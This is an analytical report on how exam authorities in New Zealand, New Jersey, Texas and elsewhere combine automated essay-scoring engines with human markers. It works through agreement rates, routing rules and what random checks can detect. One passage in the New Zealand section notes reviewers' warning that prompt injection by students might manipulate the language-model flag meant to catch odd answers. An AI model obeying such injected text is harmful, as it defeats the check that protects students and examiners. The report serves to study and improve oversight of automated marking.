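| Weighted composite | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 |

The second essay shows why a discrepancy rule matters. Without one, its composite mark is 2.9, even though one of the two marks was low and the other high. With the rule, a second person reads the essay and gives it, say, a 3. The authority could then drop the engine's mark and average the two human marks to get 2.5, or let a senior examiner's mark stand.

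The workload depends on the size of the permitted gap. Suppose that on 10,000 essays the person and the engine agree exactly on 6,000, differ by one mark on 3,500 and differ by more on 500. The rule above would require 500 second readings, for a total of 10,500 human readings. Sending every disagreement to a second person would require 14,000, and having two people mark everything would require 20,000. So under the rule above, an engine can reduce human readings by nearly half for an authority that used to mark everything twice, but it adds 5% for one that marked everything once. England's boards mark most scripts once, so an engine used in this way would improve their checks without reducing the number of examiners they need.

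Averaging the person's mark with the engine's can reduce error. Suppose the person's marks differ from an ideal mark with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the engine's with one of 0.6, and that the errors are independent. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.6²) ÷ 2 = 0.5, which is lower than either marker's alone. The best possible weights, 36% for the person and 64% for the engine, reduce it only slightly further, to 0.48. The formula sets these weights by the size of the errors, regardless of their cause. Giving the engine more weight would be hard to defend if its errors came from rewarding length and the person's were random.

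A discrepancy rule cannot detect an error that the engine and the human marker both make. An engine trained on human marks may have learned the same mistake, such as overrating a fluent, memorised essay. The rule may also send some groups' answers to a second person more often than others', so Williamson recommends monitoring which groups are affected.

### New Zealand

In New Zealand's national literacy writing test, an automated engine marks first and people then mark the answers where its errors would matter most. Students usually take the test in Year 10, at about 14 or 15, and must pass it, or meet the literacy requirement another way, to gain the NCEA, the main school qualification. Each student writes two pieces, and markers give each piece up to four marks each for accuracy, content, language and structure.

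The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) piloted automated marking on the work of about 36,000 students in 2024 and began using it for real results in May 2025. In 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025), NZQA chief executive Grant Klinkum said software would mark everything first, people would then mark at least 20,000 pieces of work near the pass boundary, and the human mark would prevail wherever the two differed.

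NZQA later described that first round in answer to an official information request. It hired 43 experienced markers, who worked blind. They marked the work of students near the boundary, where NZQA had also found that the engine's marks matched human marks less closely. They also marked every answer for which the engine reported low confidence, for instance because the answer was repetitive or very short. If either of a student's two pieces met one of these conditions, they marked both. In all, they marked 20,128 students' responses, more than 36% of the total.

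The engine gave the same mark as the human on 64.9% of the individual criteria and came within one mark on 99.3%, against a target of more than 90%. That target was undemanding because, on a scale this short, an engine that gave every answer a 3 would be within one mark of every human 2, 3 or 4. Klinkum had told 1News that agreement in the pilot was 80%, as good as between human markers. NZQA later put exact agreement in the pilot at 62%, presumably using a different measure.

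A commercial engine did the live marking in both 2025 rounds, while NZQA used its own engine for quality checks. NZQA commissioned the New Zealand Council for Educational Research to evaluate the in-house engine. *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) found that it matched the human mark on 79.7% of criteria in the May 2025 round. The reviewers had merged the two lowest marks, which makes agreement easier, so this figure is not directly comparable with the commercial engine's 64.9%. The in-house engine's average QWK was 0.717, compared with about 0.6 for a typical pair of human markers.

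NZQA's own engine took over the live marking in May 2026. People then blind-marked about 16,500 scripts, roughly 30% of the total, according to Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*. NZQA selected three groups:

- about 10,000 scripts with marks near the pass boundary
- about 5,500 that the system had flagged for low confidence or because the content raised a safety concern
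- up to 1,000 to which the engine had given very low or very high marks.

A rough calculation shows why it makes sense to concentrate on the boundary. The engine's typical error was about 1.2 marks out of 16 per piece of writing. If the errors on a student's two pieces are independent, the typical error on the total out of 32 is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 marks. A typical error could easily change the result of a student one mark from the boundary, but an error would have to be about three times as large to change the result of a student five marks away.

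This reasoning covers ordinary errors but not the occasional gross one, such as a good mark for an essay on the wrong topic. NZQA relies on flags from a language model to catch those. Dong and Darr were unsure whether the model would notice that a student had copied out the question or the marking criteria, and they warned that prompt injection might manipulate the flag. The flags also wasted some of the markers' time, because about a quarter of the flagged scripts in the second round of 2025 were blank and a simple program could have removed them.

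The engine agreed well with human markers in 2026. It matched the human mark on 79.6% of criteria, with an average QWK of 0.763, and its total for a piece of writing was within one mark of the human total 84.5% of the time. Dong and Darr found no substantial differences between groups of students. Agreement was weakest on accuracy, which covers grammar, spelling and punctuation, with a QWK below 0.70 on three of the four tasks.

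The engine also seemed to distinguish poorly between some of the criteria. The correlations between its rounded marks for content, language and structure were at least 0.90, compared with about 0.62 for human markers. A student with good ideas and poor organisation would therefore probably get similar marks for both. That may hardly affect the total, but it makes the separate marks less useful to a teacher.

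All three groups depend on the engine's output or flags for an answer. If the engine gives a clear pass, with high confidence, to a student who should fail, the script is unlikely to reach a human marker. Dong and Darr suggested adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, because the selected scripts do not represent the whole. They also suggested that NZQA could now mark fewer scripts near the boundary, or let people review the engine's marks there instead of marking blind. The second change would save time, but NZQA would lose its independent comparison for the scripts that matter most.

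People also control the engine itself. NZQA retrains it on human-marked answers and intends to do so before each main round. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026), which NZQA also commissioned, describes how four approvers test each new version and someone checks the results before they leave the system. ClearPoint judged the system well suited to its current use but found gaps. Staff had to download students' answers by hand and clean up the files, which risked altering the answers. NZQA had not yet documented its framework for monitoring fairness. It also had no way to run an earlier version of the engine, which would make it harder to investigate an old mark or check whether retraining had changed the standard.

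### New Jersey

New Jersey has used three different arrangements in about ten years. Around 2016, it began having one person and one engine mark each piece of writing, with a second person reading any essay on which they differed widely, according to Jeffrey Hauger, who ran the state's assessments at the time. His account appears in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, republished from the news company Advance Local Media. The state later stopped marking every essay twice, and by 2025 an engine alone marked about 90% of essays.

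In spring 2026 New Jersey introduced new tests, including one that students take in their third year of high school to show they are ready to graduate. Students who do not pass can use other tests or a portfolio of work instead. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says the writing test consists of one long answer, which markers judge on composition and on conventions such as grammar. The mathematics tests have no long written answers.

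Cambium, the new contractor, planned to train its marking engine on human-marked answers from the previous autumn's practice tests. The engine would mark first and flag "unusual" or "borderline" answers for people. Cambium assumed in its proposal that 25% of answers would go to human markers. Another company, Measurement Incorporated, would train and supply them. A state spokesman said that Cambium does not use generative AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

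People's share of the marking was due to rise from about 10% to 25%, but the actual share may have been much higher. *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting* (Schiff and Boczany, 2026), a presentation by two state officials, attributes the delay in that year's results partly to "extensive hand scoring" of the writing. The other cause was the need to set new pass marks. The presentation does not give the percentage marked by hand. The state released the graduation results on 17 August and the rest on 18 September, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026).

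New Jersey also could not have copied New Zealand's method that year, because officials set the pass marks only after the marking was complete, so nobody could pick out the students close to them. "Borderline" presumably meant an answer that fell between two marks on the scale. A student who wrote such an answer may be nowhere near failing, and a student who narrowly fails may have written an essay that was easy for the engine to mark.

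Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reassess the writing of any student who fails a section marked by AI. This would protect students who had wrongly failed but would not identify those who had wrongly passed. In an article that Government Technology republished, Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consultancy that advises states, was comfortable with engines marking about 80% of writing, because the systems still need people behind them. New Jersey's 2025 arrangement exceeded that share.

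### Other American states

Exam authorities may return to human marking when they change their questions, as New Hampshire planned to do in 2024. Officials told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that the state had relied on computer-assisted essay marking for at least five years. That year it introduced more varied essay questions, including stories as well as persuasive writing, and planned to have people mark all the essays, then use their marks to train a new engine. An engine that needs training saves little labour in its first year on new questions, and it saves labour later only if the state keeps using similar questions.

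Some states have combined automated marking with random checks for a decade. Ravipati (2016) reported in *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* that several members of PARCC, a group of states that shared tests, planned in 2016 to have engines mark about two-thirds of essays and people mark the rest. About 10% of all answers, chosen at random, would get a second mark. Any state could still ask for people to mark everything.

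Large US states also use automated scoring engines. In the technical report on its test for English learners, the California Department of Education describes both human and AI scoring for written answers but lists only human scoring for speaking tasks. The Florida Department of Education's *Florida FAST, B.E.S.T., and Science and Social Studies Statewide Assessments* has an appendix on automated scoring. Texas sends answers that the engine scores with low confidence, and those with certain condition codes, to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. In Massachusetts, faulty automated marking led to about 1,400 wrong scores in 2025.

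Most of these systems grew out of engines that developers train on marked answers. The Center for Assessment (2026) observes that language models now supplement these engines. In New Zealand, for example, a language model flags odd answers while a separately trained engine gives the marks.

### Admissions tests and England

Automated marking came early to university admissions tests. Williamson describes it as well established in the GRE, which many American graduate schools use, and in TOEFL. It suits these tests better than most school exams because their tasks and candidates are similar from one sitting to the next, so the work of training and testing an engine is useful for many sittings.

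In *what automarking means for language test validity and integrity*, the organisation behind IELTS, another English test for university applicants, considers a hybrid of automated and human marking essential for now. Engines have difficulty judging organisation and the development of ideas, and an applicant can lose a university place because of a wrong mark.

England does not allow AI to be the sole marker, but Williamson reports that Ofqual particularly supports work on using it for quality assurance. An engine could flag unusual answers for a senior examiner. It could also mark the same answers as an examiner, and if the two marks differed widely, the board could check the answer or give the examiner more training.

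Using an engine to check examiners would extend the method of seeding. An examiner who marks 1,000 answers sees about 50 seeds, while an engine could provide a comparison for all 1,000. Its marks would be less trustworthy than the definitive marks on seeds, but that matters less when comparing examiners with one another. If the engine marks every answer half a mark too high, every examiner will look half a mark too severe, but one who looks two marks too severe will still stand out. The comparison works only if the examiners receive similar answers. It would also be unfair to an examiner who correctly rewards unusual work that the engine marks too low.

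### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who marks first | What people mark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARCC states, 2016 plan | Engine for two-thirds of essays, people for one-third | One-third of essays; a random 10% of all answers get a second mark | Ravipati |
| New Jersey, from about 2016 | A person and an engine | Every answer, with a second person for large discrepancies | Government Technology |
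| New Jersey, 2025 | Engine | About 10% of essays | Government Technology |
| New Jersey, 2026 plan | Engine | 25% of answers, including unusual and borderline ones | Government Technology |
| New Hampshire, 2024 plan | People | Every essay, partly to train a new engine | New Hampshire Public Radio |
| New Zealand, May 2025 | Commercial engine | Over 36% of students' work: near the boundary or low confidence | NZQA |
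| New Zealand, May 2026 | NZQA's own engine | About 30% of scripts: near the boundary, flagged, or with extreme marks | Dong and Darr |

The percentage of answers that people check is a poor guide to how well they control the marking, because much depends on how the authority chooses those answers. A random 10% gives a fair estimate of the engine's overall accuracy but leaves about nine in ten borderline candidates with only one mark. New Zealand's 30% covers most borderline candidates but gives a much less reliable estimate of the engine's accuracy for everyone else.

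It also matters whose mark counts. NZQA said in 2025 that the human mark would prevail. In New Jersey's plan, people score the answers that the engine flags, so their scores presumably count. A second mark on a randomly chosen answer may be used only to check the engine, in which case it does not directly benefit the candidate.

### Why authorities do it

Williamson finds that the most common motive for automated marking is efficiency, meaning less time, lower cost and fewer human experts. Other motives are greater consistency and a process candidates perceive as fairer.

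NZQA emphasises speed. Schools had told it that faster results would help them support students before the next chance to take the test, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. Results in 2025 came 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024, though NZQA credits other improvements as well as the engine. New Jersey expects a similar benefit in 2027, when it plans to return the main spring results by 30 June, almost two months earlier than in previous years. The state's experience in 2026 suggests that the time saved depends on how much of the writing people still have to mark.

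In the article that Government Technology republished, Marion's view is that automated marking makes financial sense for states, and Hauger describes New Jersey's earlier system as a tool for efficiency. The saving depends on how many human readings the engine replaces. For every 1,000 answers, New Jersey's older design needed at least 1,000 human readings, and its 2026 plan needed about 250. Neither figure includes the marking that people do to train the engine.

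The case for consistency is strongest within a single round, when one version of the engine marks every answer. It is weaker across rounds if the authority retrains the engine between them, as NZQA does, because the standard could shift, much as it might with a new team of examiners.

In another reply to an information request, NZQA wrote that the May 2025 process had produced results as accurate as human marking, or more so. The published agreement rates lend some support to the claim of equal accuracy, but they cannot show that the engine was more accurate than human markers. They use the human mark as the correct answer, so any improvement on it would count as a disagreement.

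NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025) calls automated marking in high-stakes assessment a bold step compared with what most other countries do. NZQA now plans to pilot it in some end-of-year NCEA exams, and to pilot using AI to decide which marks given by schools most need moderation. Any expansion will still require skilled markers to train the engines and check their work. Williamson warns that assessment expertise may decline if people do less marking, which could eventually leave authorities without enough experienced examiners to do these checks.

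## How Texas decides which answers a person marks

Texas has published enough about its marking for outsiders to follow an answer through the system and estimate what the checks miss. Students there take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from grade 3 (age 8 or 9) into high school. In spring 2024 a scoring engine marked 9,690,388 written answers in reading and language arts, and people then marked 28.2% of them.

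The results matter more to schools than to most students. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), a low mark in grades 3 to 8 has no effect on a student's grades or progress, while passing the high school tests is a common way to meet a graduation requirement. The state uses the results to rate schools and districts from A to F. If a school fails five years in a row, the education commissioner must close it or appoint a board of managers.

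### The written questions

Texas redesigned its STAAR tests in 2023 and now asks six to seven times as many written questions as before. People marked all the answers that spring. The state then tried the automated marking engine on the same answers, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from a regional support centre for schools. It began using the engine for official results in December 2023, and the number of zero scores rose that month.

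Each reading test in spring 2024 had three written questions. One, worth one mark, asked students to rewrite a sentence or two more clearly and correctly. Another, worth up to two marks, asked about a passage they had read. The third was an essay. A marker gives an essay up to three marks for ideas and up to two for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. An essay that gets zero for ideas must also get zero for conventions. The state adds two markers' marks together, so an essay is worth up to six marks for ideas and four for conventions.

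### From the engine's mark to the final mark

Cambium, which also marks New Jersey's tests, supplies the engine. The engine measures spelling, sentence variety and other features of the writing, including some related to meaning. Developers train it on human-marked answers from earlier trials of the questions.

For essays, the engine uses one model to predict the first human marker's mark and another to predict the second's, then works out the most likely total. Suppose that, for ideas, the first model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to marks of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to marks of 1, 2 and 3. A total of 3 can come from 0 + 3, 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.46. This is the most likely total, so the engine gives the essay 3 out of 6 for ideas.

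The engine marks every answer written for the English-language tests, while people mark all the answers on the Spanish ones. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, describes four steps that decide whether a person marks an English answer too:

1. Fixed rules give zero to an answer that is blank, refuses the task ("I don't know"), repeats the same text or is mostly in Spanish. An essay also gets zero if it has eight words or fewer, or if 80% of it matches the passage, question or directions. A minimum length applies to one-mark answers as well. These answers do not go to a person.
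2. The system picks about 10% of the remaining answers at random.
3. Answers with certain other condition codes go to expert markers. One code is for unfamiliar vocabulary. Another is for essays with an odd engine mark, such as a very short essay with a mark above the minimum, or one on which the two models differ by more than a mark.
4. Answers in the lowest tenth for confidence go to people.

The human markers work blind. Two people mark each essay, and if they differ by more than one mark on ideas or conventions, an expert marks it and the state doubles the expert's mark. Each short answer is marked by one person, and a quarter are also marked by a second, with an expert settling any difference. The human mark always replaces the engine's, even for answers sent to people only because of the random draw.

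A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the engine on human marks from part of the random sample. The new version re-marked all the answers, and any further ones it flagged went to people for marking. Answers that a person had marked kept the human mark, and the rest got the new version's mark. Officials had told The Texas Tribune that the engine would not learn from one answer to the next and would always follow its original programming. The first claim is consistent with this procedure, but the second is misleading because the version that gave the final marks had learned from that spring's answers.

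Finally, a district can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. The Texas Tribune reports a $50 fee, which the state waives if the mark goes up.

### Who marked what in spring 2024

| Outcome | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Person marks: random check sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Person marks: condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Person marks: low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
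| Engine's mark stands | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| Number of answers | 6,467,813 | 3,222,575 |

The low-confidence figures are well above 10% because both versions of the engine flagged answers, and not always the same ones. The state requires people to mark at least 25% of the answers for each grade and subject, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

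### How closely the engine matched people

The random sample is the fairest measure of the engine's marking. On short answers, the engine's mark matched the human mark slightly more often than two people's marks matched each other. The engine did clearly worse on low-confidence answers.

| Short answers | Engine and human agree exactly | Two humans agree exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random check sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
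| Low-confidence sample | 72.5% | 78.9% |

Averaged over 16 questions, the engine matched the human mark in the random sample on about 96% of one-mark answers and 79% of two-mark answers, while two human markers agreed on 94% and 76%. The comparison slightly favours the engine because its marks are compared with the final human mark, which an expert has sometimes corrected, whereas the human figures compare two uncorrected marks. The engine had also been trained on about a fifth of the short answers in the sample.

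Essays are marked on longer scales, so exact agreement is lower. For ideas, marked out of six, the engine gave the same total as the human markers on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade. For conventions, marked out of four, the range was 54% to 61%. The engine gave no more zeros for ideas than people did. In grade 5, for example, people gave zero to 47% of the essays in the random sample, and the engine gave zero to 38%. These figures leave out the automatic zeros.

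Only one pair of people marks each essay, so Texas cannot compare the engine's totals directly with those of a second pair. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of combined marks, can roughly predict how well two pairs would agree. In grade 6, the QWK between the two people's marks for ideas was 0.78, so the formula predicts a correlation of 2 × 0.78 ÷ (1 + 0.78), or about 0.88, between the totals of two pairs. The engine's QWK with the human total was also 0.88, so it seems to have agreed with one pair about as well as another pair would have.

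The state's standard for essays is lenient. By the same estimate, the grade 6 engine could have become far less accurate than a second pair of people and still passed. Essay totals have to meet only the fixed limits from 2012, a QWK of 0.70 and an SMD within 0.15. The test that compares the engine's QWK with that of two people applies to short answers but not to essay totals.

Officials review the results daily during marking. According to The Austin Chronicle, the agency says it stops marking if an engine does not match human marking well enough, then has the engine reprogrammed and re-marks all the affected answers.

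### Results for different groups of students

The agency repeated the comparison for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and white students, for students from low-income families, and for "emergent bilingual" students, who are still learning English. The engine met the standards for every group on all the one-mark questions and essays. On one of the eight two-mark questions, its exact agreement with human markers fell too far below the markers' agreement with each other for boys and emergent bilingual students.

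Across all grades, the engine's average essay mark was within 0.04 standard deviations of the human average for each group. The largest gap on any single essay question was for white students in grade 3, whose average mark for conventions was 0.15 standard deviations below the human average, at the limit. The gap for Latino students was 0.08 in the same direction.

This is good evidence that the engine did not mark these groups very differently from how people did. But it covers only essays the engine marked in the ordinary way, not those that received an automatic zero.

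### One essay in ten gets an automatic zero

The rules gave automatic zeros to about 322,000 essays in spring 2024, including almost 16% of grade 3 essays. Nearly half of all automatic zeros were for essays of eight words or fewer, and about two-fifths were for copying.

The random sample appears to leave these essays out. The rules come first in the agency's list of steps, and the sample is 9.0% of all essays but almost exactly 10% of those that remain after the automatic zeros. If so, the random check would not find essays that a rule wrongly gave a zero.

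Most of the zeros are probably right, since an eight-word answer is too short to develop an idea. The zeros given under the copying rule are less certain. Human markers have a code for essays with no original writing, but a 300-word essay that is 80% copied from the passage still contains 60 of the student's own words. Those words may deserve no marks, but a person would have to read them to decide.

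The published figures can also be used to estimate which students receive the automatic zeros. In grade 6, the random samples contained 38,821 two-mark short answers, which rarely receive automatic zeros, but only 35,671 essays. Both samples are about a tenth of the answers left after the automatic zeros, so those zeros explain most of the difference of 3,150. Students from low-income families account for 2,639 (84%) of that difference, although they wrote 61% of the short answers. Emergent bilingual students account for 43% of the difference and wrote 26% of the short answers.

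In the other grades, the same calculation suggests that low-income students wrote 72% to 81% of the missing essays. These estimates are rough because the samples vary by chance and a few students have no essay on record. They also do not show that the zeros were wrong, since low-income students may hand in more very short or copied essays. But the rules clearly affect these students more, and the agency's comparison of student groups does not cover the rules. Having people mark a small random sample of the automatic zeros would show, at little cost, whether the zeros were right.

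However, the agency has suggested that it might stop sending people the answers that the engine flags for unfamiliar vocabulary, because expert markers gave zero to at least 97% of them. This would save expert time but make marking slightly less accurate. In grade 3, for example, about 3% of the 1,868 flagged essays earned at least one mark for ideas.

### What the engine learned from

Retraining helps because an engine trained on trial answers from 2022 may be out of date by 2024, and the new answers show how students are writing in the live test. But Cambium retrained the engine before people had finished marking the random sample. On average, Cambium had marks for 29% of the short answers in the sample and 17% of the essays. For English II, a high school test, it had marks for only 2,515 essays, or 6% of the sample. It used 376 of those to test the new version, which then marked more than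 450,000 essays.

The available answers were also easier to mark than average. The agency explains in a footnote that the two human markers had agreed on most of them. Disputed answers probably arrived later because an expert had to settle them. The effect was smaller for essays, since the state accepts a difference of one mark between two people. Even so, the QWK between the two people's marks for ideas in grade 6 was 0.86 on the essays used to test the new version, compared with 0.78 in the full random sample.

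An engine that learns mainly from clear cases may do worse on ambiguous ones, and a test on clear cases will make it look better than it is. The engine's ideas total differed from the human total by two or more marks on 9.4% of the grade 6 test essays, compared with 12.9% of the full random sample. The agency partly addresses this problem by also publishing results for the full sample, on which the engine still met the standards.

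The easier answers may also have affected the routing. Cambium used test answers from the same set to train the model that predicts whether the engine will match a person, and to set the confidence threshold for the lowest tenth of answers. If typical answers are harder than these, more than a tenth of them will fall below the threshold and go to a person. This may be why people received 24.3% of grade 7 essays for low confidence, when two versions that each flagged a tenth could together flag at most 20%.

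The agency wants to get human marks back sooner so that it can retrain the engine earlier in the testing period. It is also considering using only the retrained version to choose which answers people mark. To keep people marking 25% of answers, it would then raise the confidence threshold or enlarge the random sample.

### What low confidence finds

The answers sent to a person because the engine has low confidence in its marks are harder to mark. Two people agree on them less often than on other answers, and the engine's agreement with people falls even more. But the threshold is relative to each question, so the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence may contain few wrong marks if the question is easy, and many wrong marks may remain among the other nine-tenths if it is hard.

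The one-mark question in English I is an extreme case. People marked 75,321 low-confidence answers to it and gave 95.1% of them the same mark as the engine, changing about 3,700 marks. Two people agreed with each other on 94.6%, so the extra marking probably did little for accuracy. Texas could correct more marks with the same number of people if it set one standard for expected error across all questions, which would send them fewer of these answers and more essays.

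### Essays that keep the engine's mark

Nearly two million essays kept the engine's ordinary mark in spring 2024. No person marked them, so any estimate of their error rate has to come from the essays that people did mark. The ideas mark in grade 6 is a useful example because the engine's marks differed widely from those of human markers.

1. Leaving out essays with condition codes, there were 356,226 essays in grade 6, of which 35,671 were in the random sample. That leaves 320,555.
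2. People marked 69,199 of those for low confidence, or 21.6%. The other 78.4% kept the engine's mark.
3. The random sample should contain the same mixture. In the sample as a whole, 12.9% of the engine's totals were two or more marks away from the human total. Among low-confidence essays, the figure was 29.3%.
4. If *x* is the percentage among the remaining essays, then 12.9 = 0.216 × 29.3 + 0.784 × *x*, so *x* is about 8.4.

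So the engine's ideas mark was probably at least two marks away from the one people would have given on about 8% of the grade 6 essays that nobody checked. About 247,000 essays kept the engine's mark, so this comes to roughly 21,000. The estimate assumes that low-confidence essays were as common inside the random sample as outside it. The same method gives these results for other grades:

| Test | Random sample: two or more marks apart | Low-confidence sample: two or more marks apart | Estimate for unchecked essays |
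|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 7.2% | 10.3% | 6% |
| Grade 4 | 10.6% | 21.1% | 9% |
| Grade 5 | 11.6% | 22.8% | 8% |
| Grade 6 | 12.9% | 29.3% | 8% |
| Grade 7 | 8.2% | 12.3% | 7% |
| Grade 8 | 7.9% | 11.6% | 7% |
| English I | 7.0% | 13.3% | 6% |
| English II | 12.2% | 21.6% | 11% |

The estimate for all grades is roughly 150,000 essays. English II has the highest rate, and Cambium also had the fewest essays for retraining on that test. The two human markers also agreed less on English II essays than on most others, so the small training set may not be the cause of the high rate.

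When the engine and the human total differ by two marks, the error may be in either. By the Spearman–Brown estimate, a second pair of people would have disagreed with the first about as much as the engine did. Having people mark all two million essays would therefore have changed many marks without necessarily making them more accurate. Some of the differences must still be plain mistakes by the engine.

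### Savings and the number of markers

Published figures for the savings differ because they measure different things. In 2024 the agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year compared with hiring human markers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the agency gave the same range in 2026 for the extra cost of marking all essays by hand. The Austin Chronicle, citing an agency representative, puts the net saving between 2023 and 2024 at about $9.8 million. "Net" presumably means after paying for the engine. If so, $9.8 million is the better figure for what Texas saved in the first year, and $15 million to $20 million is the likely cost of returning to human marking.

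More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article. Full human marking would therefore cost only about $5 to $6 per student, but it would also delay the results.

Published figures for the number of markers differ. An agency official told The Texas Tribune in 2024 that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 that year. The figures in The Austin Chronicle imply a fall from about 15,000 to about 5,000. One figure may cover more tests or count people each time the state hires them, but neither article explains the difference. Both show a cut of about two-thirds, which is the safest figure to use. In 2026 the agency said that marking essays by hand would take four to five times as many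 people as it now employs, which is roughly consistent with people marking about a quarter of the answers.

### Changes since 2024

STAAR places students in performance levels according to their total marks. Since December 2025, people have automatically re-marked the essay of any student whose total is within one mark of the next level up, the Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts in a bulletin. A state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The re-marking began with the high school tests, and the agency's *2026 STAAR 3-8 Student Data File Format* includes a new field for it in the younger grades.

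Like New Zealand's system, this directs human marking to the students for whom a small error matters most. But it covers only students just below a boundary, so it will not find a student who is just above one because an essay was marked too high. It can also miss larger errors. If the engine gives an essay two marks too few and the student ends up two marks short, nobody re-marks the essay unless the district asks.

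The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* explains that districts receive a report of the original and new marks for each essay automatically sent to people for re-marking. Statewide totals from these reports would show how often the engine is wrong near a boundary, but not how often it is wrong overall.

House Bill 8 also abolishes the English II test, according to *Across the Lawn* (2025), a newsletter from the education advocacy group Raise Your Hand Texas. Students still took the test in spring 2026.

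In a separate correction in September 2026, about 27,200 students gained marks on reading questions that ask for a word, number or phrase, after content experts reviewed the marking. An agency spokesman said the engine had marked none of those answers (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

Menchaca reported that people were still marking about a quarter of the answers in October 2026. It is harder to establish whether the engine still marks as well as it did in 2024. Cambium retrains it for each round of tests, and in July 2026 the list of studies accompanying the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* included the spring 2023 trial and the spring 2024 results, but no equivalent for 2025 or 2026. The 2024 results come from the agency and its contractors. A bill put to the Texas Legislature (2025) proposed that an independent body certify the marking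 method as accurate and free of measurable bias against certain groups of students.

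## What a random sample can and cannot detect

Texas has people mark a random sample of about a tenth of its written answers. Such a sample can be used to estimate how good the marking is overall, to detect that something has gone wrong, and to correct the marks of the candidates in it. A sample large enough for one of these purposes may be far too small for another.

### Correcting marks and estimating quality

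Random checks correct few of the wrong marks. If an engine marks 800 of 10,000 answers wrongly, a random 10% sample should contain about 80 of those errors. People correct these, and the other 720 or so stand.

Having people mark the essays the engine is least confident about corrects more marks than having them mark a random sample. In the Texas Education Agency's 2024 figures for grade 6 essays, the engine's mark for ideas differed from the human mark by at least two on about 4,600 essays in the random sample and 20,300 of those routed for low confidence. The previous section estimated that the marks would have differed by as much on roughly 21,000 essays that nobody checked. Human markers therefore replaced about 10% of these marks through the random sample and about 44% through low-confidence routing. They read nearly eight essays for each of these replacements in the random sample, but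 only three or four among the low-confidence essays.

Random sampling is much better for estimating overall quality. The likely error of an estimate is its standard error, which is the typical gap between the rate in a sample and the true rate:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of answers in the sample. If people mark 1,000 answers and disagree widely with the engine on 7%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of 7%, between 5.4% and 8.6%. A random sample of 1,000 answers gives almost the same precision whether candidates wrote 50,000 answers or 5 million.

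A modest sample can still give the wrong result when an engine is close to a limit. Texas requires the engine's exact agreement with people on short answers to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people. On one English II question, the engine failed on a test set of 1,919 answers, where it was 7.1 points below, but passed on the full random sample of about 45,000, where it was 4.6 points below. The test set had a margin of error of about two points either way, and it was not a random selection because its answers came from those that people had marked early.

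### Finding at least one fault

Suppose a fault is so plain that any checker would recognise it, such as a zero for an excellent essay. If it affects a proportion *p* of answers and people check *n* at random, the chance that they see at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p) is the chance that a single answer was marked correctly, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* answers were.

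| Share of answers with the fault | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a random sample of *n* answers contains no marking faults, the true fault rate *p* could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, which gives roughly 2.996 ÷ *n* when *p* is small. If a check of 300 answers finds no faults, the fault rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 10,000 faulty marks in an exam with a million answers.

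This assumes that checkers notice every fault. If they notice only half, they must check 600 answers without finding a fault to rule out a fault rate above 1%.

The same arithmetic is discouraging for a single school. Suppose a school has 60 essays, of which five are badly mismarked, and someone checks six at random. The chance that the first essay is sound is 55/60, the chance that the next is also sound is 54/59, and so on:

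55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58 × 52/57 × 51/56 × 50/55 = 0.58

If five of a school's 60 essays are badly marked, a random 10% sample misses all five 58% of the time. A moderator would have to read 27 of the essays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 10% sample that gives an excellent national estimate therefore gives a single school little protection.

### When a fault looks like ordinary disagreement

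With essays, the authority usually sees only that the engine and the person disagree. Because they routinely disagree, the authority has to notice when they disagree more than usual.

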